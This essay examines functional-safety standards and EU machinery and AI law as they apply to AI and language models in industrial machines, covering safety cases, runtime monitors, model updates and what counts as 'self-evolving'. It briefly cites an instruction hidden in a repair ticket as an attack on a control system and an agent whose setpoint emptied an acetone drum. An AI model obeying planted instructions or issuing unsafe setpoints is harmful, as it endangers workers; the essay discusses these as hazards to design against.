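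TS 22440 is meant to turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* gives April 2026 as the end of the comment period for the draft of the third part, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft in October. The new IEC 61508 may therefore be published before TS 22440 is finished. If it keeps the wording of the 2025 draft, developers of class II systems would then have to meet requirements that are still being written.

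Car makers are further ahead because they already have ISO/PAS 8800, a published specification for AI in road vehicles that works alongside their functional-safety standard, ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies both to a model that estimates a battery's charge. The engineers derive the model's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and revisit the vehicle's safety concept if the model can't meet them.

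### The case for keeping generative models out

Many engineers would keep AI out of safety functions for now. Lundteigen, a professor of safety systems, expects AI to be used inside such functions only in rare cases, according to the online presentation *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024). Lundteigen instead recommends it for repetitive tasks around them, such as classifying failure reports or finding contradictory assumptions in hazard studies. A safety function with AI would need extra steps that existing standards don't cover, including data preparation, monitoring for drift and decisions about retraining.

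Safety functions also often don't need AI. A pressure trip, for example, compares one reading with one limit, and a language model would add ways to fail without improving the comparison. CISA and its partner agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

### The case for new kinds of evidence

In the same presentation, Myklebust, who helps write functional-safety standards, calls IEC 61508 "somewhat outdated" and proposes a safety case (also called an assurance case), a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the IET, the British engineering institution, similarly argues that AI developers need alternative safety arguments because their methods are very different from those the standards recommend. It proposes ten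 areas of evidence, from data to human factors, but warns that following its advice may not be enough to comply with the law.

The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 allows a company to use a safety case to show that it has met all the relevant requirements. The draft doesn't offer safety cases as an alternative for requirements the company can't meet.

A safety case for AI needs evidence. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. These measures would help an engineer estimate a demand rate, but like any other failure count, they are limited by the number of test hours available.

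Monitoring can make testing more manageable. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a verifiable monitor that watches an AI component and brings the system to a safe state when it detects a failure. If the AI fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, the combined system fails dangerously once in a million hours. Engineers could support the first figure by running the AI for about 3,000 hours without a failure, which takes four months on one machine. They could support the second by deliberately introducing 2,995 errors, if the monitor catches them all. These two feasible tests would replace a single test lasting 342 years. However, the introduced errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones, and the equipment would have to be able to reach a safe state in time.

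Another option is to use diverse channels, where two different models assess the same situation and the equipment stops if either detects danger. If each model misses one danger in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss one in a million. But if 1 percent of the dangers one model misses are also missed by the other, both miss one in 100,000. Models trained on similar data may well share more errors than that.

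The argument for monitoring AI with a simple monitor is strongest where AI is least needed. If such a monitor can recognise every dangerous state of a pressure vessel, it can serve as the safety function without AI. AI would add more where no simple sensor exists, such as in recognising that a robot is about to leave a sharp edge facing a worker, but engineers can't easily build a simple monitor for that hazard.

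A company could install such a camera model as an extra safeguard and claim no risk reduction for it. TR 5469 puts AI used this way at level C, so a class III camera would have no accepted route, even if it could only stop the robot. That seems too strict where stopping is harmless, and an engineer could reasonably argue for level D there. The argument fails if the robot is holding a heavy casting over a walkway, because a false alarm could itself create a hazard.

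## European machinery law and AI

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but machines sold in the European Union must meet its safety law. From 20 January 2027 that law will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. It covers machines, safety components sold separately, and assemblies of machines that work as one. A company that builds a machine for its own use also has a manufacturer's duties, so a factory that links a press and a conveyor into a single line can become the manufacturer of that line.

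The manufacturer assesses the risks, designs the machine to meet the requirements in Annex III, and documents how the machine meets them. It then declares that the machine conforms and attaches the CE mark. For most machines, no outside body checks this work. If a machine is built to a harmonised standard, which is a European standard whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers.

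According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), no harmonised standard under the regulation dealt with AI as of August 2026. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to also consider the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability.

### Duties that apply to every machine

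The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks in the same order of preference as ISO 12100 and to assess how machines in an assembly affect one another. Someone would therefore have to consider the slowed conveyor and the faster press together. The regulation's recitals, which explain its aims, add that the assessment should cover software updates the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale.

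Several requirements for control systems fit the failures of generative models well, although legislators wrote them for control systems in general:

| Requirement in Annex III | Example with a generative model |
|---|---|
| Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations | A generated pump program ignores the guard door |
| Foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations | An operator approves a dangerous setpoint |
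| The control system must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties | Someone hides an instruction in a repair ticket |
| Settings must not change in an uncontrolled way that could be hazardous | A chat interface raises the speed instead of lowering it |
| A connection to another device must not lead to a hazardous situation | A remotely hosted model sends a wrong command |
| A piece that the machine is holding must not fall | A robot loses its permission while carrying a casting |

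The regulation prescribes results and leaves the methods to the manufacturer. No one can guarantee that a language model will never make a mistake, so the manufacturer has to show that its mistakes can't hurt anyone. Where the state of the art doesn't allow this, Annex III requires the design to come as close to it as possible.

Under the "protection against corruption" requirements, manufacturers must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental or deliberate changes. For a machine with a language model, that would include the rules in any validator that blocks unsafe commands. The machine must also be able to list the installed software it needs to operate safely and must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration.

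The regulation imposes two logging duties. All control systems must keep a record of interventions, and of each version of the safety software, for five years after the upload. If the machine has "self-evolving" behaviour, software that performs a safety function must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for one year. Both records serve only to prove conformity when a national authority gives reasons for asking, and the regulation gives injured workers no right to read them.

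Further requirements apply to self-evolving machines designed to work with some autonomy. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. Where relevant, they must also communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way. A robot that accepts any spoken request would have trouble meeting the first requirement, because nobody has defined its task.

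### What counts as self-evolving

The term also determines who checks the safety functions. Part A of Annex I lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", along with similar systems built into a machine. For these, the manufacturer must use a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess conformity. The body can examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's quality system or verify each unit, and the manufacturer can choose which.

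The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning on the factory floor clearly qualifies, but most models stop learning after training. Intertek (2025), a certification company, thinks these models count too, because their behaviour is learned and can be hard to predict. Intertek sells assessments of this kind, so it would gain from the broad reading.

The recitals support arguments both for and against requiring outside assessment of frozen neural networks. One recital exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network meets the first condition but arguably not the second, since nobody programmed its behaviour directly. Another recital justifies outside assessment on the grounds of AI's opacity and dependence on data, which are equally problems in a frozen model. However, "evolving"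 normally means changing over time, which a frozen model does not do, and the risk-assessment rules refer to a machine's intended evolution during its lifecycle.

I find the broad reading of "self-evolving" somewhat more convincing for safety functions. Annex III already prohibits machines from changing their own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could be hazardous. If the term covered only models that learn in service, it would apply to few systems that are legal to sell.

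Language models add a further complication because a machine's behaviour can change even while the model's parameters stay fixed. An agent that reads a growing log of past events may respond differently next month to the same alarm.

The European Commission is preparing a guide that could reduce the doubt, though it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that national and industry experts endorsed the chapter on corruption on 5 November 2026, but that in October the editorial group still hadn't agreed on the text about AI safety functions. Manufacturers may therefore have to choose an interpretation within weeks of the regulation taking effect.

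### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, was meant to apply alongside the Machinery Regulation. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, and that product requires third-party assessment. (It has a separate list of high-risk uses, such as certain biometric systems.)

The AI Act would have added duties for high-risk systems in areas that machinery law mostly leaves to general principles. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists these as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. For example, a company selling a camera that detects workers would have had to check whether its training images were good enough, then monitor how the camera performed in customers' factories.

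On 7 May 2026, negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to change how the AI Act applies to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change law and took effect on 27 July. It moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. For products in Section B, the Act still determines which AI systems are high-risk, but its requirements for those systems do not apply directly.

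The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council). The Digital Omnibus requires these rules to apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to each act and can extend this to four, so the Commission would have to adopt the rules by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the date. Manufacturers would need them well before that to redesign their products.

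Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that follows them will count as meeting the requirements for high-risk AI in the Machinery Regulation's Annex III, but that annex currently contains no requirements specific to high-risk AI.

### A frozen model that proposes setpoints

The Machinery Regulation applies to the whole spray-coating machine, even if a frozen language model only suggests a speed, which the operator accepts or rejects. The manufacturer has to consider what happens if the model suggests a dangerous speed and the operator accepts it, and make this harmless through a speed limit in the controller, a guard or some other means. If the model runs in a distant data centre, a faulty connection must not create a hazard either.

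No outside body has to assess the model, because Annex I of the Machinery Regulation doesn't list spray-coating machines and the model isn't a safety component. The regulation limits that term to parts designed or intended to perform a safety function.

The AI Act's definition of a safety component is less clear. As amended by the Omnibus, it covers any part that either is meant to prevent or reduce risks or would endanger people or property if it failed. The Omnibus states that user assistance and performance optimisation are not safety functions, so the model falls outside the first category. But it could fall under the second if it suggests a dangerous speed.

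This makes no difference for the spray-coating machine, which needs no third-party assessment, so the model can't be high-risk on this ground. It could matter for an injection-moulding machine that workers load by hand. Part B of Annex I lists such machines and lets manufacturers assess them without a notified body only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. It is unclear whether a machine with that option "requires" third-party assessment. A recital in the Omnibus suggests that a product can contain high-risk AI even if its manufacturer uses such an option, but the recital refers to products in Section A, which no longer includes machinery.

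### A frozen model that performs a safety function

Suppose instead that an AI model stops a packaging machine when a camera shows a hand reaching in. The model's purpose is to prevent injuries, so it performs a safety function under both laws. The Machinery Regulation, however, uses the term "safety component" only for components sold separately. A camera system that the machine's manufacturer develops and builds into the machine is an embedded system, which Part A covers if it is self-evolving.

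The assessment therefore depends on two things:

| | If frozen models count as self-evolving | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Camera sold separately | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements |
| Camera developed and built in by the machine's manufacturer | Notified body, for the camera system only | Manufacturer's own assessment |

On either reading, a camera sold separately will probably need assessment by a notified body. Part B lists devices that detect people, and their manufacturers can skip outside assessment only if they follow suitable standards, which don't yet exist for AI.

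The meaning of "self-evolving" matters much more for the built-in camera. If the term excludes frozen models, no outside body checks the camera. The camera is then also not high-risk under the AI Act, since nothing about the machine requires third-party assessment. The safeguards due in 2028 would not apply to it, even though the safety of a worker's hand depends on it. A manufacturer could avoid outside assessment by developing its own camera instead of buying one that a notified body has checked.

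Under either reading, the manufacturer must still establish the limits of the safety function, prevent hazardous changes to its settings, and keep the five-year record of software versions. It must keep the one-year record of decisions only if the machine counts as self-evolving.

### A model replaced after the sale

Suppose that the spray-coating machine's language model runs on its supplier's servers, and that the supplier replaces it a year after the sale. A change to a machine can be a "substantial modification", and whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. The Machinery Regulation sets four conditions, all of which must be met:

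- The change happens after the machine is first sold or put into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Many model updates would fail the second condition because the manufacturer planned for them. The manufacturer's original risk assessment should then have covered those updates, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The manufacturer can still set limits that protect people whatever the next model outputs.

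An unplanned update can make a machine more dangerous and still not be a substantial modification. Suppose the new model's suggestions increase the demands on a safety function like the pressure vessel's from one to ten a year, which would more than double the accident rate. The factory would first have to notice the increase. If it can then bring the risk back down by narrowing the range of permitted setpoints in the ordinary control program, it needs no new guard and no change to the safety control system, so the fourth condition isn't met and the law requires no new conformity assessment.

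If a machine uses a hosted AI model, the buyer may not be able to tell from the machine that the model has changed. The EU Machinery Regulation requires evidence of changes to software installed on the machine, but a hosted model is installed elsewhere. A careful buyer would therefore require the supplier to announce every new version and keep the old one available while the new one is tested.

If the update counts as a substantial modification, the next question is who made it. It could be the model's supplier, which may not know that its model is connected to this machine. If the factory's own engineers switched models, the factory becomes the manufacturer. The regulation exempts only non-professional users who modify machines for their own use.

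Frequent model replacement also reopens the argument about what counts as "self-evolving". A model that its supplier replaces every six months does not learn in service, but the operator still sees the machine's behaviour change twice a year.

### The dispute over moving machinery

Machine builders had campaigned for the move. During the negotiations, VDMA, the German engineering industry's association, argued that the move could reduce bureaucracy. It said it would rather keep the original rules than accept a half-hearted compromise, which it warned could cause more confusion. The plasticportal.eu article *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* quotes VDMA's deputy director, Hartmut Rauen, as saying that the AI Act was causing uncertainty and delaying the adoption of industrial AI.

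Industry groups complained that manufacturers would have to prove the same thing twice. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from a technology industry association, estimated that avoiding this would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in first-year compliance costs. According to the Machinery Regulation, about 98 percent of companies in the sector are that size. CECIMO's *SIMPLIFICATION PRIORITIES FOR THE DIGITAL OMNIBUS* (2025), from the European machine-tool builders, added that standards for high-risk AI were unlikely to be ready before the end of 2026. It also warned that manufacturers might have to do the cybersecurity work twice, first for the Machinery Regulation and then for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

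The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers could include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. In an article for Social Europe, the ETUC describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague in its path. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The ETUC fears that workers will lack protection until 2028 and that the Commission may then weaken the safeguards. It adds that the AI Act's standards can only show manufacturers how to meet legal duties that already exist.

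industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, likewise sees a major regulatory gap. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* raises a different concern, that machinery law was not designed for AI's effects on fundamental rights. An AI system that sets the pace of work, for instance, may affect workers without injuring anyone.

The unions are right that there is a gap, but its length depends on the comparison. The Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months before the new AI requirements are due, and machines sold in that time may stay in factories for decades. Compared with the original timetable, under which the whole AI Act would have applied by August 2027, workers will wait a year longer. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products until 2 August 2028, so machinery will fall behind those products only if the Commission is late.

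The Machinery Regulation has rules for self-evolving systems, including outside assessment and records of decisions, so the ETUC overstates the gap when it writes that the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The regulation does lack detailed duties on training data and bias, and its general provisions on product testing and complaints are weaker than a duty to monitor every high-risk system after sale.

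The forklift also shows that the definition of "self-evolving" may matter more than that of "safety component", which the unions worry legislators will narrow. VDMA proposed limiting safety components to parts that a product can function without, which might have excluded a driverless truck's navigation system even if the same system also avoids people. The final text doesn't include that limit, and a brake meant to prevent collisions clearly fits the definition. But Annex I doesn't list ordinary forklifts. If the forklift's manufacturer develops the braking system itself and frozen models don't count as self-evolving, the system isn't high-risk. The ETUC's example would then remain outside the new rules even if the Commission copied every safeguard faithfully and on time.

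Manufacturers avoid a second assessment procedure, but the Commission is supposed to reintroduce most of the AI Act's substantive requirements through delegated acts. How much work manufacturers save will depend on how well the Commission fits those requirements into the existing risk assessment.

### Hazards from outside the safety component

Both sides argue mainly about AI that protects people. But a model with no protective role can still create a hazard, as the agent in the acetone plant did. TR 5469 therefore calls for extra assurance even when a model affects safety only indirectly.

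Under European machinery law, a model that proposes setpoints falls under the general duties for the whole machine. These duties are strict, since no error in the control logic may lead to a hazardous situation. But in most cases the manufacturer judges for itself whether it has met them, without a harmonised standard for AI or a notified body. The delegated acts due in 2028 won't change this, because they cover only high-risk systems.

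The second alternative in the AI Act's definition could cover some of these models, since it includes parts whose failure endangers people. The third-party assessment condition would still exclude most of them, because Annex I lists only a few kinds of machine. Suppliers can partly control whether the first alternative applies, because it depends on the purpose they state. A company could sell the same collision-warning camera as a protective system or as "driver assistance", and the second description would give it an argument for lighter rules.

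Regulators have a reason to limit the strictest duties, because requiring outside assessment for every model that could contribute to an accident would cover maintenance forecasts, scheduling software and perhaps the chatbot that explains the manual. A narrower test would require assessment only if a model's output can change a machine's movement, energy or process conditions without an independent check that keeps the result safe. The manufacturer of the spray-coating machine could then avoid assessment by setting a fixed speed limit in the controller. The acetone plant's agent would still need it, because its range check allowed the setpoint that emptied the drum.
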